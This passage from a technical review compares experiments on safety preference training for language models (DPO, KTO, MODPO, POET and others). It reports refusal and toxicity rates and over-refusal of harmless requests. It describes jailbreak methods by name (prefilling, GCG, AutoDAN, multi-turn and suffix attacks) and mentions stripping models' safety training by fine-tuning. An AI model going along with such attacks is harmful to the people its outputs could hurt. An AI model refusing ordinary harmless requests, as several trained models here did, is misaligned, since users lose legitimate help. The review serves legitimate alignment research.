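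A study of Singlish, the English creole spoken in Singapore, gives a reason to think they might have. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) trained SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B for Southeast Asian languages, on texts from Singaporean web forums. For unsafe prompts, they paired a refusal written by GPT-4o with the model's original answer. For harmless prompts, they kept only the model's answer. DPO needs pairs, so it could use only the unsafe prompts, while KTO could use both kinds.

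The main models trained on 25,000 examples, half with unsafe prompts and half with harmless ones. The test set had 12,500 prompts of each kind.

| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| SFT, then KTO on both kinds of prompt | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |
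| SFT, then DPO on unsafe prompts only | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| DPO on unsafe prompts only | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |

KTO learned much faster when trained on unsafe prompts alone. Its loss settled sooner and it assigned higher rewards on those prompts. Lim and colleagues explain that refusing is then always correct, which makes the task simpler. But including harmless prompts left the final toxicity almost the same, and without them the model refused nearly a third of harmless requests. DPO had the same problem, and without SFT beforehand it refused more than two thirds of harmless requests.

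When every chosen response is a refusal, a model can fit the training data perfectly by always refusing. This is the reverse of the earlier example, in which ordinary pairs taught a model to comply with everything. With the harmless examples included, always refusing no longer fits the data. This evidence suggests that safety training needs ordinary data if the model is to remain useful.

The Singlish result doesn't show whether dilution makes a model less safe. Half of the mixture concerned unsafe prompts, so safety data was not sparse. SFT had also reduced toxicity to 9.8% before KTO began, which left little toxicity for KTO to remove. On ToxiGen, a separate test of toxic statements about minority groups, training on unsafe prompts alone led to slightly fewer toxic answers (4.5%) than training on the mixture (5.9%).

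Measured toxicity may also stay above zero even when a model refuses every unsafe prompt. After SFT and KTO on both kinds of prompt, the model refused 99.6% of unsafe prompts, yet the classifier labelled 8.7% of its answers toxic, so at least 8.3% of the answers were counted as both refusals and toxic. Some refusals may have repeated offensive words from the prompt, or the classifier may have reacted to the topic. Small differences in toxicity between the trained models are therefore weak evidence of which is safest. The paper also claims a 99% reduction in toxicity, but a fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is a reduction of 83%.

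### Pairs need a contrast, but the evidence is less tidy than it looks

If uninformative pairs are part of the problem, a model trained only on such pairs should learn little. Zhang, Chen and colleagues came close to testing this with four sets of around 10,000 SPA-VL pairs, which differed in which models wrote the responses. The suffix test in the table uses the same AdvBench instructions but adds an instruction to begin the answer with an enthusiastic yes.

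| Models that wrote the responses | AdvBench | AdvBench with suffix | Harmful questions with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 98.1% | 99.8% | 20.5% |
| Three safest models | 32.5% | 65.4% | 9.7% |
| Five relatively safe models | 14.8% | 35.0% | 6.6% |
| Five least safe models | 9.0% | 60.8% | 6.7% |
| All 12 models | 0.6% | 6.5% | 2.5% |

The researchers conclude that a model needs safe responses to learn to be safe and unsafe ones to learn to avoid bad answers. The first and last groups fit this well, since responses from all 12 models gave far better results than those from the three safest, with about the same number of pairs.

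But the groups don't correspond exactly to pairs of safe or unsafe responses. Two of the three "safest" models gave unsafe answers to 7.6% and 26.0% of the HarmEval questions, so their set probably contained some informative pairs. The least safe models also gave some acceptable answers. Training on their responses cut the attack success rate on the plain AdvBench instructions from 98.1% to 9.0%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such data can't make a model safe.

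The number of models is another confound, because responses drawn from 12 models are more varied than responses drawn from three, even if both sets have the same share of informative pairs. The comparison between the two groups of five models is fairer. In that comparison, the relatively safe models did much better on the test with the suffix and somewhat worse on the test without it.

The figures for the 12-model set are also inconsistent. What appears to be the same model has an AdvBench rate of 0.6% here and 5.8% in the comparison of dataset sizes, and its unsafe rate on HarmEval is 6.1% in one place and 0.4% in another. The large gaps in the table probably hold despite these inconsistencies, but gaps of a few points may not.

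Xu and colleagues ran into a related difficulty with SafeRLHF. They wanted a model that put safety before helpfulness, so they chose the more helpful response when both responses in a pair were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Pairs with two safe responses therefore teach only helpfulness, while pairs with two unsafe responses favour the less harmful one.

Removing those pairs might raise the share of useful lessons, but the result would also depend on the model that training starts from. Xu and colleagues show why with a tiny example. A model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and never produces a third. The dataset contains one pair, in which the first response beats the second. If training leaves the first with probability $a$ and the second with probability $b$, the DPO loss is

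$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss reaches its minimum whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not. Ideally, the model would give all the probability to the first response, but the loss is the same if it gives that response 0.1 and the remaining 0.9 to the third response, which appears in no comparison. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one such unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23.

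When both responses in a pair are unsafe, the probability that training takes from the worse one might go to a refusal or to a new unsafe answer, and the pair doesn't determine which. A model that already refuses harmful requests before this training is more likely to end up refusing.

SafeRLHF experiments that examined the starting model and the preference data as separate influences on DPO found that it worked better when the model's outputs were closer to the responses in the dataset. A new starting model could therefore raise the safety rate without any change to the preference pairs. If an experiment changes both at once, the gain can't be attributed to the pairs alone.

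The same confound affects the comparison between targeted and general datasets. In the Egida pairs, the rejected responses were answers the model had just written. This close match to the model's own output may explain the pairs' success as much as the absence of ordinary data does.

### The experiments point away from a simple shortage

None of these studies varied only the share of safety pairs in a fixed general dataset. The Egida mixtures come closest, but even their lowest share of safety pairs is well above the sparse range. The studies also didn't deliberately reverse any safety labels, so they can't show how many contradictory pairs it takes to undo the benefit of the correct ones.

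SPA-VL gives a rough lower limit on how many contradictory pairs DPO can tolerate. The classifier rated 11.7% of chosen responses unsafe, so at most 11.7% of pairs favoured an unsafe response over a safe one. In that worst case, contradictory pairs would make up 22% of all pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Training still nearly eliminated unsafe answers, which agrees with the simple model, where labels that are wrong 22% of the time leave a strong preference for safety. However, the true rate could be much lower, and these labels didn't come from people choosing whichever answer they found most useful.

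Small, targeted sets improved safety both in models that had already had safety training and in LLaVA, which had followed almost every harmful AdvBench instruction. By the earlier count, TuluDPO contains roughly 5,500 to 13,600 samples that raise a safety problem, which is more than most of the Egida models needed. A general dataset can therefore contain enough safety samples. If training on it still fails to improve safety, the more likely causes are that few of those samples contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one, that the labels favor something other than safety, or that the ordinary pairs interfere.

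One weakness of that inference is that targeted sets differ from general ones in several ways at once. Their contrasts are sharper, their labels are cleaner, and a good answer is often defined more narrowly, as a refusal. A model may need only 2,000 examples to learn to refuse, which is mostly what the attack tests measure, but many more to learn where a helpful medical answer becomes dangerous.

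Two series of training runs would separate the remaining explanations. The first would keep 2,000 safety pairs fixed and add general pairs until the safety share fell from 100% to 2%, with every safety pair seen equally often. If attack success rose, the added general pairs would be the cause, because the number of safety examples would not have changed. The second would keep the mixture fixed and reverse the labels on 10%, 30% and then 50% of the safety pairs. Both series would also need to test harmless requests, since the Singlish study shows that a model with a low toxicity rate may also refuse most of them.

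## Can safety gains stay weak even when the pairs are clearly labelled?

About 2,000 targeted pairs brought most of the safety gain in three of the four Egida models. But other researchers have trained on many harmful prompts, with labels that favour safe answers, and seen little improvement or even a decline. They attribute this to the DPO loss or to how developers make the pairs. If they are right, adding more safety pairs of the same kind may not help.

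### The preferred answer can become less likely

In likelihood displacement, the chosen response becomes less likely even as the DPO loss falls, so other responses must become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied which responses gain by training small models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 (an average over ten runs with different prompts). "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

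Clearly labelled pairs can still produce weak safety gains because of how a model scores the next token. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, and it has a vector of the same length for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the inner product of its vector and the hidden state. When each response in a pair is a single word, DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors have in common. If the two words are "No" and "Never", both express disagreement, so the update does little to encourage disagreement and may even encourage agreement.

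In the invented example below, each vector has two numbers. The first measures disagreement and the second measures reference to time. "No" minus "Never" is (−0.5, −1), and the table shows the effect of moving the hidden state by that amount.

| Word | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Never | (1.5, 1) | −1.75 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
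| Yes | (−1, 0) | +0.5 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

"No" is now 59 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, so the loss has fallen. But the model has become more than twice as likely to answer "Yes".

Displacement can also be harmless. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" became more likely instead.

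### Pairs of similar refusals made models comply

A longer response has a hidden state before every token. Razin and colleagues add these states up, giving one sum for the chosen response, $S_w$, and one for the rejected response, $S_l$. Their similarity score, called CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - \lVert S_w \rVert^2$$

The score is zero if the two sums are identical and negative if they have nothing in common. It can rise above zero when the rejected response is similar but longer, because its sum then has more terms. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

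To test this, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and trained models on 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell. On the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen responses became more likely. Simpler measures, such as the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict these drops in probability.

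The safety experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers to every harmful prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other answers, and a general reward model chose between answers with the same label. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate, though it was meant to raise it. On the training prompts, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on new prompts.

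In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, much like pairing "No" with "Never". Refusal rates fell after training on only these pairs, and also after training on only the pairs with no refusals. But training on just the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates. Adding an imitation term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Training on a separate set of pairs, with responses from many models and human labels, caused no displacement.

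In the simple model of safety pairs and ordinary pairs, an uninformative pair adds nothing to the weight on safety, but here such pairs did harm. All the prompts in this dataset were harmful, but few pairs contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one. Displacement therefore depends partly on sparsity, because pairs of near-identical answers take up more of the data as informative pairs become scarcer. The remedy differs from the one for sparsity, though, since deleting 95% of the pairs worked better than keeping them all.

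The theory also predicts more displacement when labels are contradictory, meaning that the same response is preferred for one prompt and rejected for another. This could easily happen with a stock refusal.

### DPO can stop pushing before a refusal is likely

In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) used pairs with the contrast that most of those refusal pairs lacked. A safety-trained model wrote the chosen responses, a model with its safety training removed wrote the rejected ones, and people checked them. The researchers still expected DPO to teach refusal poorly, for two reasons that follow from its gradient.

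The first is that DPO gives a pair less weight as the gap between the responses grows, whatever caused the gap. With β at 0.5, the value in their experiments, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1 once the harmful answer has become 81 times less likely, even if the refusal has become no more likely. Further training on the pair then does little to raise the refusal's probability. The problem should be milder at the usual β of 0.1, where the weight falls more slowly.

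The second reason is that the loss doesn't limit the probability of responses outside the pair. If an update that favours the refusal also favours another harmful answer, that answer can take probability from the refusal.

DOOR, a method from Zhao, Cai and colleagues, replaces DPO's comparison with two separate goals. The first is to train the model to imitate the refusal, including when the prompt already contains the beginning of a harmful answer. The training signal for the refusal doesn't weaken as the gap between the responses grows. The second is to make the harmful answer less likely than it was under the reference model.

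The methods were tested against several attacks. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. GCG and AutoDAN automatically search for prompts that get past a model's safety training. A multi-turn attack works towards the harmful request over several messages. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B.

| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
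|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| SFT on refusals | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |

DPO did clearly worse than SFT only on prefilling. The two were level on GCG and AutoDAN, and none of the methods gave much protection against multi-turn attacks. On Gemma-2-2B, prefilling attacks also succeeded more often against DPO (6.0%) than against SFT (1.0%). DPO's weakness in these tests is therefore trouble returning to a safe answer after a harmful start, rather than a general inability to learn refusals.

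The probabilities are consistent with this. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave the words of the safe response a lower probability than the original model did. So the chosen response can become less likely even when the two responses in a pair are very different, at least in the unusual case where it follows a harmful opening.

### Whole-response training can miss the opening words

A model's first few words often determine whether it will refuse. DPO's implicit reward sums the log-ratios of all the tokens, so it gives the opening tokens no extra weight. If the chosen response is a 30-token refusal and the rejected one is a 300-token set of instructions, training can lower the loss by making the last 270 tokens of the instructions less likely, which has little effect on whether the model begins with "Sure" or "Sorry".

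*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fix called POET, which cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one before training. In the example, both responses would have 30 tokens, and the opening would make up a much larger share of the comparison.

In theory, cutting the responses doesn't change the best possible model if the comparison also includes the reward still to come after the cut. Nobody knows that value, so POET leaves it out. Xiao and colleagues justify this by showing that differences in quality appear early in a response and then level off. They also had models complete the shortened responses, and a reward model ranked the pair the same way as before in 91.4% to 98.5% of cases.

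For safety, they trained two models on PKU-SafeRLHF, with the safer response always chosen, and tested them on harmful AdvBench instructions.

| Starting model | Safe answers, DPO | Safe answers, DPO with POET |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.2% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.3% | 87.3% |

The source of the pairs and their labels stayed the same, so a difference in how much of the data concerned safety can't explain the gain. This is the clearest evidence that DPO can make poor use of a plentiful safety signal. But the experiment doesn't include the models' safety rates before DPO, so we can't tell whether ordinary DPO helped or harmed Mistral. It also didn't test whether the safer models refused harmless requests.

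The gain may have less to do with opening words than Xiao and colleagues suggest. They compared POET with two other methods on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, using a win rate that corrects for length. Ordinary DPO scored 12.9% and POET 24.7%. D²PO, which gives early tokens the most weight, reached only 15.1%. SamPO reached 22.4%, even though it reduces the influence of length by randomly selecting tokens from anywhere in the response. Shortening both responses by the same proportion, which leaves their lengths unequal, helped much less than making them the same length. Most of the benefit on that test seems to come from removing the difference in length. Xiao and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons for safety, where the opening probably matters more.

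POET could also remove the part of a response that makes it unsafe. If a medical answer gives sensible advice for 200 words and then recommends a fatal dose, cutting it to the length of a shorter answer may leave two acceptable texts, one of which is still marked as rejected.

### Pairs from two models can teach style instead of safety

Developers often create pairs by taking the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected one from the model they are training. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other ways of making pairs. The experiments used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all with the same earlier SFT, and built 10,000 pairs from the same SafeRLHF prompts each time. The table averages the results over the six models. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o gave the answer the highest harm score.

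| Chosen response | Rejected response | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer, ranked best by a reward model | Model's own answer, ranked worst | 14.3% |
| Best answer from a pool of 11 models | Worst answer from the pool | 22.2% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | Original human-labelled pairs | 25.7% |
| Best answer from a pool of 6 similar models | Worst answer from the pool | 28.3% |
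| GPT-4o's answer | Model's own answer | 53.8% |
| A larger open model's answer | Model's own answer | 54.8% |
| Dataset's chosen answer | Model's own answer | 56.5% |

In the three worst methods, the chosen and rejected responses always come from different writers, so a model can lower the loss by moving away from its own style, whatever the answer says about safety. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps. A linear classifier could also tell those chosen and rejected responses apart with hardly any overlap. Once the loss is that low, DPO gives each pair a tiny weight, so the remaining pairs can teach the model very little.

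Wang, Chen and colleagues looked for the feature that let the model tell the chosen answers from the rejected ones. Training one model on pairs that set the dataset's chosen answers against the model's own had led to an attack success rate of 51%. The rate was 49% after they matched average lengths, 60% after they removed formatting quirks, and 53% when they kept only pairs with equally relevant responses. With 100 test prompts, each figure has a 95% interval of about ±10 points, so none of these changes had a clear effect. The researchers conclude that a subtler cue must be responsible.

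Another explanation is that many of the labels were bad. Those three methods marked the model's own answer as rejected without checking that it was unsafe. The models had already learned from 50,000 safety examples during SFT, so some of those answers were probably refusals, and DPO would have trained against them. The best method used a reward model to rank the answers, so it differed from the other three in the quality of its labels as well as the source of its responses.

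The Egida pairs make this second explanation more convincing. Their chosen and rejected responses also came from different writers, but the rejected responses were all unsafe, and training on the pairs reduced attack success. This shows that a model can learn safety from pairs with two different writers, but it doesn't rule out the stylistic shortcut, because the two studies used different models and tests.

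Developers could easily overlook the problem because the different ways of making pairs led to almost the same scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### One side of a pair can dominate

A related idea is that a model overfits whichever response it already finds easier. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate how easy the model finds each response from its uncertainty about each next token. They subtract its average uncertainty with the prompt from its average uncertainty without it. They call the difference mutual information, $I$, and treat a high value as a sign that the model understands how the response relates to the prompt.

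One experiment used 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Half of the pairs had harmful prompts, and each of these contained one safe and one unsafe response, so the safety signal was neither sparse nor contradictory. The researchers then split the data into two halves, one where the two responses had similar values of $I$ and one where the gaps were larger. Training on the half with larger gaps produced larger reward margins but slightly less safe models. For Mistral, the model was less safe by 1.28 points on one safety test and 4 points on another, differences small enough to be due to chance.

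Their method, B-DPO, multiplies the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses by two weights:

$$\lambda_w = \frac{2I_l^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha}+I_l^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{2I_w^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha}+I_l^{\alpha}}$$

where α sets the strength of the correction. If $I$ is 0.6 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the recommended α of 1.5 gives weights of about 0.71 and 1.29. Training then pushes less on the chosen response and more on the rejected one. A further factor rescales the loss to keep the overall size of the updates close to that of DPO.

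Training with B-DPO on the same pairs raised the share of safe answers on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, from 84.0% to 92.0% for Qwen2 7B, from 78.9% to 85.6% for Vicuna, and from 70.3% to 73.5% for Mistral. Ordinary DPO had also improved on all three starting models in this test, but it made two of them less safe against GCG attacks. Mistral's safety score against those attacks fell from 77.0% to 65.3% with ordinary DPO, while B-DPO raised it to 81.8%.

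These results show that changing the loss can improve safety without new data, but they support the balance explanation less strongly. On Qwen2, the two weights alone raised the StrongReject score by only 1.3 points over DPO. The rescaling factor alone raised it by 2.6 points, and combining it with the weights raised it by 8.0. Much of the benefit may come from how strongly each pair updates the model, and less from the balance between the pair's two sides.

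### Stock refusals may be easy to learn and easy to lose

The refusals themselves could also contribute to weak safety gains. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information". They argue that a model learns such a phrase as an isolated habit, with little connection to the request, and that later training can easily overwrite it.

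Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. Models learned a fixed refusal in about 100 steps, as quickly as they learned an unrelated fixed sentence. At the start of training, both fixed responses produced gradients several times as large as natural responses that explained the danger of the particular request. After more training on harmless data, models that had learned the natural responses usually stayed safer. A response's perplexity, which measures how surprising it is to the original model, partly predicted how much safety a model would lose. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.67 within each setting but only 0.28 across all of them.

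The new pairs for DPO came from 50 answers per prompt sampled from the model itself. In each pair, the chosen answer was safe and helpful, and the rejected one was usually the most harmful. The table compares training on these pairs with training on the original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, using the share of harmful answers measured before and after further training on harmless instructions.

| Model | Original pairs, after DPO | Original pairs, after further training | Natural pairs, after DPO | Natural pairs, after further training |
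|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.1% | 75.4% | 0.2% | 71.3% |
| Alpaca | 66.3% | 86.8% | 58.1% | 84.4% |
| Vicuna | 7.6% | 48.5% | 3.5% | 45.8% |

Natural pairs made Alpaca and Vicuna somewhat safer immediately after DPO but did little to make that safety last. Alpaca's share of harmful answers later rose by 26 percentage points with the natural pairs and by 20 with the original pairs. Vicuna's rose by 42 and 41 points, respectively. Only Mistral lost less safety with the natural pairs. The immediate gains might come from better-matched or better-chosen answers, since the natural pairs changed both.

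### A model can rank the pairs correctly without changing its answers

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) report an even starker failure in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, which describes the training of a Portuguese-language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They tried three times, across two generations of the model, to make it safer with DPO, but none of the attempts stopped it from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the reward margin reached 1.0, which they call perfect, but the model's answers didn't change.

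Safety gains can stay weak even with clearly labelled pairs, because training uses the probabilities of two stored responses, while users see responses the model generates. Suppose a stored refusal has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and a stored harmful answer 10⁻²⁸. If training makes the refusal 1,000 times more likely and the harmful answer 1,000 times less likely, the model now ranks them correctly, with a reward margin of about 1.4 at β = 0.1. But both responses are still so unlikely that the model may keep giving the same harmful answer as before, worded differently from the stored one.

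The first attempt fits this account well, since the model had written neither response in each pair. But a different attempt used the model's own responses and also failed. The evidence is also limited to one small model. Two of the attempts used its first generation, and the safety tests for that generation had only 16 prompts.

SFT on safe responses, refined over three rounds, eventually worked. On 218 harmful prompts, the lower end of the final model's 95% interval for safe answers was 94.1%. Menezes and colleagues also varied the share of general data in the training mixture from 10% to 60% and measured over-refusal. The trend reversed at a share of 40% to 50%. All of these runs used SFT, so they don't show what happens when ordinary pairs dilute safety pairs in DPO.

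### Length and displacement fit the Pinterest results best

At Pinterest, models were less safe after DPO or KTO than after SFT alone, so a sufficient explanation has to account for a decline in safety as well as weak gains.

| Explanation | Independent of sparsity? | Could it explain the decline at Pinterest? |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood displacement | Partly; pairs of similar answers make it worse | Possibly, at least for DPO |
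| Fading weight on refusals | Yes | Unlikely; it mainly explains a missing gain |
| Unequal response lengths | Yes | Possibly; DPO and KTO wrote very long responses |
| Cues from different writers | Yes | Unlikely; both responses in a pair came from the same kind of source |
| Uneven learning from a pair | Yes | Untested |
| Stock refusals | Yes | Unlikely; the test looked for abusive language straight after training |
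| Correct ranking without new behaviour | Yes | No; the models' behaviour changed a great deal |

The length explanation has the most direct support, because the Pinterest team observed the runaway responses. If training on unequal lengths caused them, cutting the responses in each pair to the same length should make the model's answers shorter and reduce violations. POET, which cuts pairs this way, improved safety, though the test used newer models and a dataset full of harmful prompts.

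Displacement could also have contributed to the decline in these runs. Most of the Pinterest pairs contained no response that the classifier considered unsafe, and training could have moved probability from two acceptable answers to rambling or abusive ones. Conditional SFT, which never trains against either response, didn't show the same decline. But Badrinath and colleagues didn't report whether the chosen responses became less likely, so there is no direct evidence that displacement occurred.

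Both explanations, length and displacement, are harder to apply to KTO. It trains on single responses, so there is no pair of unequal lengths to correct, and Razin and colleagues leave open whether their analysis of displacement extends to it. But like DPO, KTO sums log-ratios over every token, which lets long responses have a large influence on training. Length is therefore the more likely common cause, though none of these experiments tested it with KTO.

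## Does adding safety scores to the training loss help?

If preference labels rarely favour the safer response, or often favour the less safe one, a developer can add auxiliary safety scores. A classifier can score a whole dataset with little effort. In the Pinterest comparison, MODPO used such scores to change how strongly each label counts, while UPO used them to train on each response separately.

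### How MODPO combines labels with scores

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, introduced MODPO for developers who want to balance several goals. Suppose a developer wants responses with a high total $r_p + \lambda s$. Here $r_p$ is the hidden score behind the preference labels, $s$ is the safety score, and λ sets how much a point of safety counts. The derivation behind DPO works for this total just as it does for a single score, so the best model satisfies

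$$r_p(x,y) + \lambda s(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The labels depend on $r_p$ alone. Moving $\lambda s$ to the right-hand side expresses $r_p$ through the model's probabilities and the known safety score. Putting that into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels $Z(x)$, as before, and gives the MODPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - m\big), \qquad m = \lambda\,\big[s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big]$$

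The only change from DPO is the margin $m$. (Zhou and colleagues give the goals weights that sum to one. Dividing those weights and β by the preference weight leads to the same model and to this simpler form.) The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\; \sigma\big(m - [\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)]\big)\; \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big]$$

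Suppose λ is 1 and the chosen response is 2 points safer than the rejected one. At the start of training, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.5, while MODPO gives it 0.88. MODPO's weight doesn't fall to 0.5 until the gap in implicit reward reaches 2. If the chosen response is 2 points less safe, MODPO's weight starts at 0.12.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't restrict what the model can learn. For any scores and any set of preferences, some model fits those preferences. In theory, MODPO therefore reaches the same best model as reinforcement learning on the combined reward.

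### A fixed label always pushes in the same direction

Badrinath and colleagues argue that MODPO fails when the safety scores contradict the preference labels. The weight in the gradient is always positive, so each update raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one, even if the chosen response is far less safe. As the safety difference grows, the weight approaches zero and the model learns almost nothing from the pair.

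This is correct for a pair with one fixed label. In the example with a weight of 0.12, the loss keeps falling as the unsafe response becomes more likely relative to the safe one. The score only slows this shift. In a toy model with one logit per response, MODPO needs about five times as many small steps as DPO to open a gap of 1 point in favour of the unsafe response. That is better than following the label at full strength, but the model never learns to prefer the safe response from this pair.

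The result changes if labels for the same pair of responses vary, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Suppose seven of ten annotators prefer the unsafe response. The safety difference is still 2 points, λ is 1, and β is 0.1.

| | DPO | MODPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight of each label for the unsafe response | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Starting weight of each label for the safe response | 0.50 | 0.88 |
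| Net push from all ten labels | 2.0 towards the unsafe response | 1.8 towards the safe response |
| Best gap in implicit reward, unsafe minus safe | +0.85 | −1.15 |
| Change in the odds of the unsafe response at that gap | × 4,800 | ÷ 100,000 |

Each of the seven labels still pushes the unsafe response up, but the three labels for the safe response have over seven times the weight and outweigh them. In general, if the unsafe response wins with probability $p$, the expected push towards it is proportional to

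$$p - \sigma(\Delta + d)$$

where Δ is its current lead in implicit reward and $d$ is the safety difference multiplied by λ. At the start, Δ is zero, so the push favours the safe response whenever $\sigma(d)$ exceeds $p$. Training settles where the two terms are equal.

Zhou and colleagues point out that a developer without any preference data could use random labels. Random labels make $p$ one half, and training then settles at a gap of exactly $-d$, so the model learns only the safety scores, even though half of the labels contradict them.

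Although most real datasets have one label per pair, as in the fixed case, a model doesn't learn each pair in isolation. The Pinterest runs made only one pass through the data, so anything the models learned about insults came from many different pairs. If a model treats a thousand comparisons of an insult with a polite answer as nearly the same, their labels act like repeated draws, and MODPO can learn to prefer the polite answers even if most annotators chose the insults. The objection still applies to pairs that the model treats as unique, and to any kind of request for which annotators always choose the unsafe response.

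In the earlier theoretical model, DPO learned a weight of −0.41 on safety when the unsafe response won 60% of safety pairs. Adding a margin of 2 points for the difference in safety would raise that weight to 1.59. The margin therefore corrects contradictory labels, at least on average. It can't make safety pairs more common, because the margin is zero when two responses are equally safe.

### The Pinterest scores may have been too small to matter

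Badrinath and colleagues write MODPO's gradient without λ, so a point of auxiliary score counts as much as a point of implicit reward. Their scores ran from 0 to 1, and they weighted safety at 0.95. If training used that scale, the gradient's starting weight would have stayed between 0.28 and 0.72 even for the largest possible safety difference, far from the zero in their objection.

Most pairs would have changed much less. For two inoffensive responses with toxicity probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the starting weight would be 0.498 instead of 0.5, which makes MODPO nearly identical to DPO on such pairs. Since fewer than 10% of the pairs could have contained a response the classifier labeled unsafe, the scores had little opportunity to affect training. This explains MODPO's failure to improve on DPO more simply than the claim that MODPO degenerates, and it does depend on sparsity.

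It may also explain why MODPO looked better in its inventors' tests. Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the harmlessness labels, then used its scores as margins while training on the helpfulness labels. A reward model's scores aren't capped at 1, so they can differ by several points. Every prompt was also an attempt to provoke harmful behaviour, so many pairs should have had a real difference in harmlessness.

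In a version of the experiment where two existing reward models replaced human annotators, MODPO balanced the two goals at least as well as reinforcement learning on both rewards. Reinforcement learning was slightly better on harmlessness, which a model can achieve by refusing everything. MODPO took 4.0 GPU-hours per model, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. It also consistently beat a simpler approach that trained DPO on both sets of labels at once and weighted their losses. The experiment supports MODPO where the scores are informative and safety comes up all the time, but it didn't test MODPO on data where safety pairs are rare.

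Choosing λ remains difficult because a value that gives a rare insult enough influence could also magnify the classifier's errors on thousands of ordinary answers. The method in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* sets minimum levels for secondary goals and needs no per-response scores. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that this method produced higher rewards than its baselines on models with 1.3 billion parameters. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that conflicts between goals are widespread in the data for DPO-based methods like MODPO. It proposes constructing new responses that balance the goals better, so that training depends less on how a developer weighs two flawed responses.

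### A 2026 study of small models compared datasets, not losses

In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) used MODPO in an automated training loop called Self-MOA. They first removed the safety training from four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on harmful questions and answers. A second set of models then rewrote harmful requests to hide their intent. The model being trained answered each request several times, and two automatic judges scored the answers, one for safety and the other for helpfulness.

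The more helpful answer in each pair became the chosen response, whether or not it was safe, and the margin came from the safety scores. After about every 1,000 pairs, the researchers trained the model with MODPO and started again with new attacks. This took five to eight rounds, depending on the model.

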